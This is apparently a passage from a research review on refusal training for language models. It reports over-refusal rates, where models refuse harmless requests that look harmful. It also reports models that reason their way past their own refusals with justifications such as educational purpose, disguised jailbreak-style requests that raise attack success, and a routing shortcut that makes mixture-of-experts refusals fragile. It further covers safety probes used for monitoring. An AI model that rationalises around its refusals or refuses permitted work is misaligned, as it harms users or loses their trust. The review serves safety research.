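These comparisons don't show which part of reasoning training makes models less safe. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested this with two versions of the same 20,480 mathematics problems. One version kept the long exploratory reasoning before each solution, and the other kept only the final worked answer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on each version, then gave the models harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that produced a response with the maximum harmfulness score.

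| Model | Responses with self-rationalization | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| After answer-only training | 31.0% | 23.3% |
| After long-reasoning training | 67.3% | 53.7% |

Self-rationalization, where a response includes a justification for helping, such as an educational purpose, is distinct from compliance. After answer-only training, such justifications were five times as common as before, but attack success rose by only 3.3 points. In the long-reasoning run, the two measures had a correlation of 0.98 across checkpoints. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning gives the model a general habit of searching for ways around obstacles, including its own refusal. The long-reasoning data also contain far more text per problem, so the amount of training could account for part of the effect.

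The starting model in this experiment had not been instruction-tuned, so the result shows that a tendency to refuse weakened, not that trained refusals were lost. The Qwen model in *Safety Tax* had been instruction-tuned, and together the two results are fairly strong evidence that refusals often do not survive reasoning training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) also found that, after harmless reasoning training, models reasoned their way past their own safety training, and that a small amount of safety reasoning data largely corrected this.

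### How many examples restore refusal

About 1,000 training examples were enough to greatly reduce attack success in four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained each model on 1,000 safe responses to disguised harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones. They tested the models on 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and disguised by two automated methods. With the three best versions of the training data, average attack success fell from 52–63% to 1–13%.

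They varied the number of training examples only on the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on 1,000 examples instead of 100 made attacks succeed much less often and slightly increased over-refusal, while reasoning ability stayed stable. They also tried 2,000 examples but judged 1,000 sufficient.

Including the harmless examples in training greatly reduced over-refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model but let more attacks succeed. Without them, over-refusal reached 54.7% and attack success was 1.3% to 2.0%. With them, over-refusal was 6.7% to 12.0% and attack success was 4.0% to 7.3%. The drop in over-refusal may be smaller in practice, because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection, XSTest, as the 150 prompts used to measure over-refusal.

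In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained models on 700 safety examples, 1.7% of a set of about 40,000, and came close to the effect of training on the full set. They chose examples in which internal signs of refusal were strong during the reasoning but weak just before the answer. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from 19–38% to 3–6%, compared with 1–2.5% after training on the full set. They call these results comparable, although the smaller set left two to six times as many harmful answers. Their main comparison includes no random set of 700 examples, so the method of choosing them may matter less than it appears.

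Refusals can return with far fewer examples than that. Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model on either 10 or about 1,000 examples from each of three safety datasets. Before this training, it responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests and answered all the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

| Dataset | Safe responses, 10 examples | Safe responses, about 1,000 | Harmless prompts answered, 10 examples | Harmless prompts answered, about 1,000 |
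|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 30.2% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. This fits how quickly refusals return, but the right-hand columns show that the models refused far too often. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, while the full dataset also teaches the model to recognize when a request is harmless. Ten examples can be enough to make a model refuse, but it needs many more to learn which requests to refuse, and that learning depends on what the examples contain.

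The table also shows that a fit on one dataset would poorly predict results on another. If the share of unsafe responses falls as a power of the number of examples, the exponent is about 0.66 for DirectRefusal, 0.43 for R1-ACT and 0.03 for STAR-1, all on the same model. Two points per dataset can't establish a power law, but no single exponent comes close to fitting all three.

Refusal training can also damage reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 model on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, which contain a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. The harmful score fell from 60.4 to 0.8, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. When they instead used 1,000 SafeChain examples, which contain long safety reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the harmful score fell only to 30.8.

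Zhang and colleagues found much smaller losses with their best data, perhaps partly because of the learning rate. Huang and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10^-5, ten times the rate that worked best for Zhang's team. In Zhang's tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, higher rates reduced both reasoning ability and safety. Some of the "safety tax" probably comes from poor tuning, as do several of the apparent failures of scaling laws.

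The source of the examples matters too. Xie and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model rewrite the DirectRefusal data in its own words before training on it. The model's average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before any safety training, 48.7% after training on the rewritten data, and 18.5% after training on the original data. Rewriting therefore prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but the share of safe responses was 96.3% instead of 99.5%.

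### Why the format of the examples matters

Zhang and colleagues compared training sets of the same size that differed in the kind of reasoning before the refusal. The figures are average attack success rates.

| Model | Before safety training | Reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1 | Short reasoning | Fixed checklist | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 63.3% |
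| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 58.0% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 26.7% |

All the copied responses had passed an automated safety filter, but in about two-thirds of them, the model that wrote them rejected the harmful request in its reasoning while wavering over the harmless-looking details around it, such as a role the user had asked it to play. Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of 250 responses, one screened only by the filter and one from which they had also removed every response with this or another risky pattern. Attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 45% of the time when it was trained on the first set and 21% when it was trained on the second.

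Training on refusals with no reasoning had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter model. It worked almost perfectly on Qwen3-14B, but that model's score on programming problems fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the drop was in mathematics, where one test score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. Perhaps the models learned to skip reasoning on some problems that needed it.

Evidence on where a refusal forms helps to explain the table. The first words of a chat model's response largely determine whether the model refuses. For *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) had reasoning models generate five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each line of reasoning. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same reasoning, so whether a reasoning model refuses often depends on what it writes before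 it answers.

They then took 32 prompts for which different lines of reasoning led to different outcomes. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model continue from there ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0 and 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became clear more gradually. The two models differ in size and training, and gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which routing may affect refusal.

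If the opening of the reasoning decides the outcome, a model that still reasons at test time doesn't learn the most important step, how to begin, from examples with no reasoning. But a fixed checklist of harm categories gives it a safe way to start. *Safety Tax* is consistent with this, because even the very short reasoning in DirectRefusal was enough to restore refusals. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) goes further and trains the model to make the safety decision before the reasoning begins.

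Refusal can also fail at the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

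The cliff seems to conflict with the finding that the first sentence can decide the outcome, especially as both studies included the distilled Llama model. One possible explanation is that the classifier partly detects harmful subject matter. Its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to tell the topics apart. A model might then represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning and still be likely to comply from the first sentence. Whether or not this explanation is right, a useful training example has to connect the recognition of harm to the final refusal.

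The wording of the final answer affects over-refusal as well. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusal statements, on reasons for refusing, and on both. The models trained only on reasons refused harmless requests least often, whether they were trained on 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 examples.

### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

In most of these tests, the prompt contains the harmful request, even if in disguise. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) also tests requests whose aim becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of information, often spread across a long text. It compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with two safety-tuned versions, one using STAR-1 and the other SafePath. SafePath trains the model on a short safety primer and mixes in harmless data (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026).

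| Model | Safe responses, aim stated | Safe responses, aim inferred | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| With SafePath | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

When the model had to infer the aim of a request, 18% of SafePath's responses and 45% of STAR-1's were unsafe. A developer who tested only requests that stated their aim would have missed this and concluded that both versions were completely safe. The harmless data in SafePath did not prevent over-refusal, perhaps because ordinary harmless examples don't teach a model to recognize prompts that only look harmful. The 41.2% refusal rate comes from a test made up entirely of such prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the model would refuse everyday requests. If one everyday request in 100 resembled these prompts, the model would wrongly refuse about 0.4% of everyday requests.

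The same gap appears in much larger models, whose developers have not published how many refusal examples they used. Across 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an average of 95% of responses to the longest texts were safe when the aim was stated, but only about 42% were when the models had to infer it. In a control test with harmless aims, gpt-oss-20b worked out the aim at least 95% of the time, so difficulty in combining the pieces does not explain the gap.

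Computation at answer time also affects how safely a model responds. When Fu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, safe responses to inferred aims rose from 27.0% to 80.4%, with no extra training. Long-reasoning training has been found to weaken refusal, however, so the content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that OpenAI trained the smaller gpt-oss model to apply safety policies in its reasoning, whereas Ren's models had learned to reason only from mathematics. A fit that predicts the refusal rate from the number of refusal examples would therefore also need to include the model's reasoning effort.

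### Whether the count transferred

The chat-model figure of 500 to 1,000 examples was also a rough guide to how many examples would restore a reasoning model's refusals of openly harmful requests, but it did not predict how well the training would work. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the same number of examples left attack success at 63% or cut it to 4%, depending on the reasoning they contained. The chat-model experiments could not have shown this because their examples contained no reasoning.

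The number of safety examples is also not quite comparable between the chat-model and reasoning-model experiments. Bianchi and colleagues mixed their safety examples with 20,000 general ones, so 2,000 safety examples made up only about 9% of the training data. Most of the later experiments trained an existing reasoning model on safety data almost alone. This could be why ten examples caused as much over-refusal in a reasoning model as 2,000 had in a chat model. A developer who uses the same number of safety examples without the general ones may get a very different result.

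The training experiments also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. They varied the number of examples mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and kept it nearly fixed when comparing larger models, so they can't show whether larger models need more or fewer examples. Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that findings on distilled models may not apply to models trained differently. They report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, used 106,000 labelled prompts to train a model that scores safety during reinforcement learning. Those labelled prompts are not refusal examples, but they suggest that a large developer does not rely on 1,000 demonstrations.

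Testing the effect of model size would take little compute, at least on open models. Huang and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. Researchers could train models of several sizes on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, keeping the format and the share of harmless prompts fixed, and measure refusal, over-refusal and reasoning ability each time.

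## Refusal training in mixture-of-experts and state-space models

The estimate of 500 to 1,000 refusal examples comes from dense models. Training a dense model to refuse a request changes parameters that the harmful answer would also have used. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can instead learn to send the request to different experts, or experts that already tend to produce refusals can come to dominate the output. The measured rate of harmful answers then falls, but the experts that used to produce those answers may have changed very little.

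### Routing-aware safety alignment

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call this an alignment shortcut. Their own training method, RASA, is meant to prevent it. It has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of requests. Each pair has a plainly worded harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. The team discards any pair that does not behave this way.
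2. Find the experts that matter. For each expert, subtract how often the plain requests activate it from how often the disguised ones do. An expert active on 30% of disguised requests and 10% of plain ones scores 0.20. The top 10% to 15% in each layer count as safety-critical.
3. Train only those experts to refuse the disguised requests, with the router and all other experts frozen.
4. Freeze the experts and train the router, so that disguised requests take roughly the same routes as plain ones.

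The method repeats these steps for three rounds. Liang and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and tested whether the gains depended on routing. They recorded which experts the original OLMoE model (7 billion parameters, 1 billion active) used while reading each disguised request. They then forced the trained models to use the same experts while reading the request, but did not constrain them while they wrote their answers. The table gives the share of harmless responses.

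| Disguise | Before training | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested stories | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasive wording | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original routing removed between half and three-quarters of the gain from ordinary training. The rest remained, so ordinary training had also changed the experts somewhat, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. On Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model with only eight experts per layer, ordinary training lost about 40 points in the same test.

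However, this test favors RASA. Ordinary training had shifted the routing five to nine times as far as RASA had, so restoring the original routing changed the RASA model much less. Ordinary training also adjusts the router and the experts together, so forcing the old routes creates combinations that the model never trained with, which could cause some of the collapse. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning a model on a skill unrelated to safety, such as mathematics, and measuring how much of the improvement disappears when they restore the routing. The ordinarily trained model also still used the safety-critical experts 82% to 85% as often as before, so it had not simply learned to avoid them.

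The ordinary training was also a poor baseline. Depending on the disguise in the training data, the resulting OLMoE models refused between 72% and 100% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, and were 27 to 63 points less accurate than the RASA models on school mathematics. Much of their apparent safety came from refusing almost everything. Mixing in harmless examples, as Bianchi and colleagues did, might reduce the shortcut.

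RASA's own scores are high when the training data include all three disguises:

| Model | Harmless responses before | Harmless responses after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10–47% | 98–100% | 17% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4–9% | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | – | at least 97% | – | about 19% |

On a separate set of harmful requests, the share of OLMoE's responses that were harmless rose from 20–25% to 87–99%. Training on a single disguise often didn't generalize to the others. After training only on persuasive wording, Qwen gave harmless responses to 0% and 6% of requests in the other two disguises.

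To check that the selected experts caused the improvement, Liang and colleagues copied only those experts into the original OLMoE model. Harmless responses rose from 10% to 74%, which is good evidence that the experts themselves had changed. In a second check, resetting the selected experts in the RASA model cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of random experts cut them only to 92%. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because RASA trains only the selected experts, so resetting most of the random ones changed nothing.

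Training random experts instead of the selected ones worked just as well on the disguise used in the training data, but raised over-refusal by another 22 to 72 points. Liang and colleagues take this as further evidence of the shortcut. The result could equally mean that almost any part of the model can learn to refuse, and that the choice of experts mainly affects how selectively the model refuses.

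### What a fit of examples against refusals would miss

Refusal could be much more fragile in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense model even if both gave the same curve for harmful answers after 100, 300 and 1,000 refusal examples. By the standard used for scaling laws, matching curves would mean that the fit had transferred fully. But in OLMoE after ordinary training, the rate of harmful answers was at most 1% under the model's own routing and 39% to 46% under the original routing.

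The second figure matters if something later moves the model back to its original routing, such as further fine-tuning on harmless data or an unfamiliar kind of prompt. How often this happens is unknown. The figure does not predict harmful answers in normal use, because users never encounter the original routing there. A developer could plot both rates against the number of examples to see whether the gap closes as that number grows.

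Liang and colleagues varied the amount of data for RASA and found that using 25% to 50% of the available disguised requests usually made models about as safe as using all of them, without consistently increasing over-refusal. This doesn't show how many examples ordinary training would need to change the experts themselves. They also didn't apply the same procedure to a dense model, so the results don't show whether a mixture-of-experts model needs more examples than a dense one.

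The shortcut may also depend on the expert layout. OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral have no shared experts, while many recent models do, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Llama 4 and Kimi K2. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) applied safety training only to the shared experts, using small add-on modules equal to 0.06% to 0.25% of each model's parameters. The average score on five capability benchmarks fell by at most 1.4%. In the four models they examined, safety-related neurons were 63% to 89% as dense in the shared experts as in the other experts. Because shared experts process every token, routing alone can't bypass refusals learned there, and a count of examples might carry over better to models that have them. Nobody has yet tested this by varying the count.

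### Comparisons between mixture-of-experts and dense models

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came closest to a controlled comparison in *MoE-RBench*. They mixed 500 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data with about 50,000 general instructions, then trained mixture-of-experts and dense models on the mixture for one pass with the same settings. They paired models by number of active parameters, for example a mixture-of-experts model with 350 million and a Pythia model with 410 million. Harmfulness scores fell further for the mixture-of-experts models than for the dense models in every family.

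On this evidence, mixture-of-experts models need no more refusal examples than dense ones, and perhaps fewer. But the comparison used only one amount of safety data, so it can't show whether the curves have the same slope. Pretraining also differed, because one group of mixture-of-experts models came from splitting up Llama 2, while its dense counterpart was OpenLlama, a separately trained model. The experiment also didn't test routing, so it can't rule out a shortcut through the router as a reason for the faster improvement.

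In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) at Amazon had several AI agents discuss how five safety policies applied to each request, then trained two models on the resulting reasoning and answers. The paper calls these models Mixtral and Qwen, but the one it calls Mixtral is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which is dense. The real Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, only generated the training data, so the study does not provide a second comparison of architectures.

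The study is still useful as a control, because it shows how differently two dense models of about 7 billion parameters can respond to the same data. Each was trained on about 9,000 examples, half of them safety examples and half general. The table compares training on ordinary safe answers with training on the deliberated reasoning.

| Share of safe responses | Before training | Ordinary safe answers | Deliberated reasoning |
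|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, real-world unsafe prompts | 31.0% | 33.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen, real-world unsafe prompts | 95.5% | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| Mistral, disguised requests | 51.1% | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, disguised requests | 72.8% | 59.5% | 95.4% |

The deliberated data raised Mistral's score on the real-world prompts by 55 points and Qwen's by one. Mistral had received no safety training, while Qwen already had and could gain at most 4.5 points, so the gains are a poor measure of how efficiently either model learned. Training on ordinary safe answers made Mistral safer but Qwen much less safe. If two dense models can differ this much, a difference between one dense and one mixture-of-experts model is weak evidence about architecture unless both start out equally safe.

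Rankings of finished models also don't separate the effect of architecture from that of safety data. The three safest models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) were all mixture-of-experts reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. But GLM-4.5-Air, also a mixture-of-experts model, was less safe than Llama 3.1-8B, a much older dense model. Developers' choices of safety data could explain both results.

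### A law for safety probes

For monitoring, unlike refusal training, researchers do have a fit across many amounts of data. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags harmful content. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 dense models from five families, with between 32 and a million labelled examples. They fitted

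error = F + (0.5 - F) × B/(B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels and N is the model's size in billions of parameters. F is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and it falls as a power of N. An error of 0.5 is guessing. The constant B sets how many labels the probe needs, because it covers half the distance from guessing to F when D = B/√N.

The equation kept the same form in all five families, but B ranged from 400 to 3,400 on a test of telling true statements from false ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that puts the halfway point at about 150 labels in one family and about 1,300 in another. B therefore has to be refitted between families even without a change from dense to mixture-of-experts.

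Wu and Wei also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. With a million labels, its probe error was 0.044. The line for dense models in the same family gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. By interpolation, the model's error matches that of a dense model with about 13 billion parameters, so neither its total nor its active parameter count would have predicted the error. A refusal law that includes model size could have the same problem with mixture-of-experts models.

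### State-space, hybrid and diffusion models

There appears to be no published comparison of a state-space or hybrid model with a transformer given the same safety training. The available evidence comes from models that were already trained. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) looked for the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests in transformers, the state-space model Falcon-Mamba, the recurrent model RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2. They found that a simple rotation could align one model's signal with another's.

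A harm detector carried over from Llama 3.1 to Falcon-Mamba in this way needed few new labels. When labels were scarce, it caught 11.4 percentage points more harmful prompts than a detector trained only on those labels, with both falsely flagging 5% of harmless prompts. If different architectures represent harm this similarly, refusal training may be able to build on similar representations in each. But Bosco and Srinivasan had to choose the layers and strength for steering with the signal again for each model. They also did no safety training, so their results don't show how many examples refusal training needs.

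There is also evidence that fine-tuning in general can affect state-space models and transformers differently. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) measured how much models improved when the prompt included worked examples, in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*. Before instruction tuning, Mamba improved 38% as much as comparable transformers and Mamba-2 improved 82% as much. After instruction tuning, they improved 81% and 132% as much. Learning from examples in a prompt is different from refusal, but the result is a reason not to assume that a fine-tuning dataset has the same effect on every architecture.

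Diffusion language models also lack a matched comparison. *A2D* (2025) and *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) propose safety training designed for them. The data requirement might differ because diffusion models don't have to write from left to right. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a model that does tends to continue as it began, so safety training can change only the first few tokens and the rest will follow. A diffusion model can fill in positions in other orders, so a refusal at the start may not determine the rest of the answer in the same way. It might then need more examples, or examples that teach it to refuse from any partly written answer.

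### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare a dense transformer, mixture-of-experts models with and without shared experts, a state-space model, a hybrid and a diffusion model. Researchers would pretrain them on the same text and give them the same instruction tuning, with no refusals in it. They would then train separate copies of each model on 0, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 refusal examples, keeping the wording of the examples and the share of harmless prompts fixed. Each architecture would need its own learning rate, chosen by the same procedure.

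The fine-tuning would take fairly little compute. Six architectures, six amounts of data and three random seeds make 108 runs. At 15 minutes each on eight processors, the runs would take just over a day, not counting hyperparameter tuning. Pretraining the matched models would take much more compute, but researchers could begin with an existing pair, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and its hybrid counterpart.

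The safety tests would have to be large. If two architectures truly give harmful answers 4% and 8% of the time, 200 prompts would produce about 8 and 16 such answers, a difference that could be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the expected counts are 40 and 80, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. The researchers would also measure over-refusal and reasoning at each amount of data, and repeat the safety test on the mixture-of-experts models with the original routing restored.

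If the ratio between the numbers of examples two architectures need were constant, the fit would need only a shift in its offset, but if the ratio grew as the target became stricter, the fit would have to be redone. If a mixture-of-experts model matched the dense curve only when its own router chose the experts, a developer could still use the dense model's example count to predict refusals but would need a separate count for making those refusals last.
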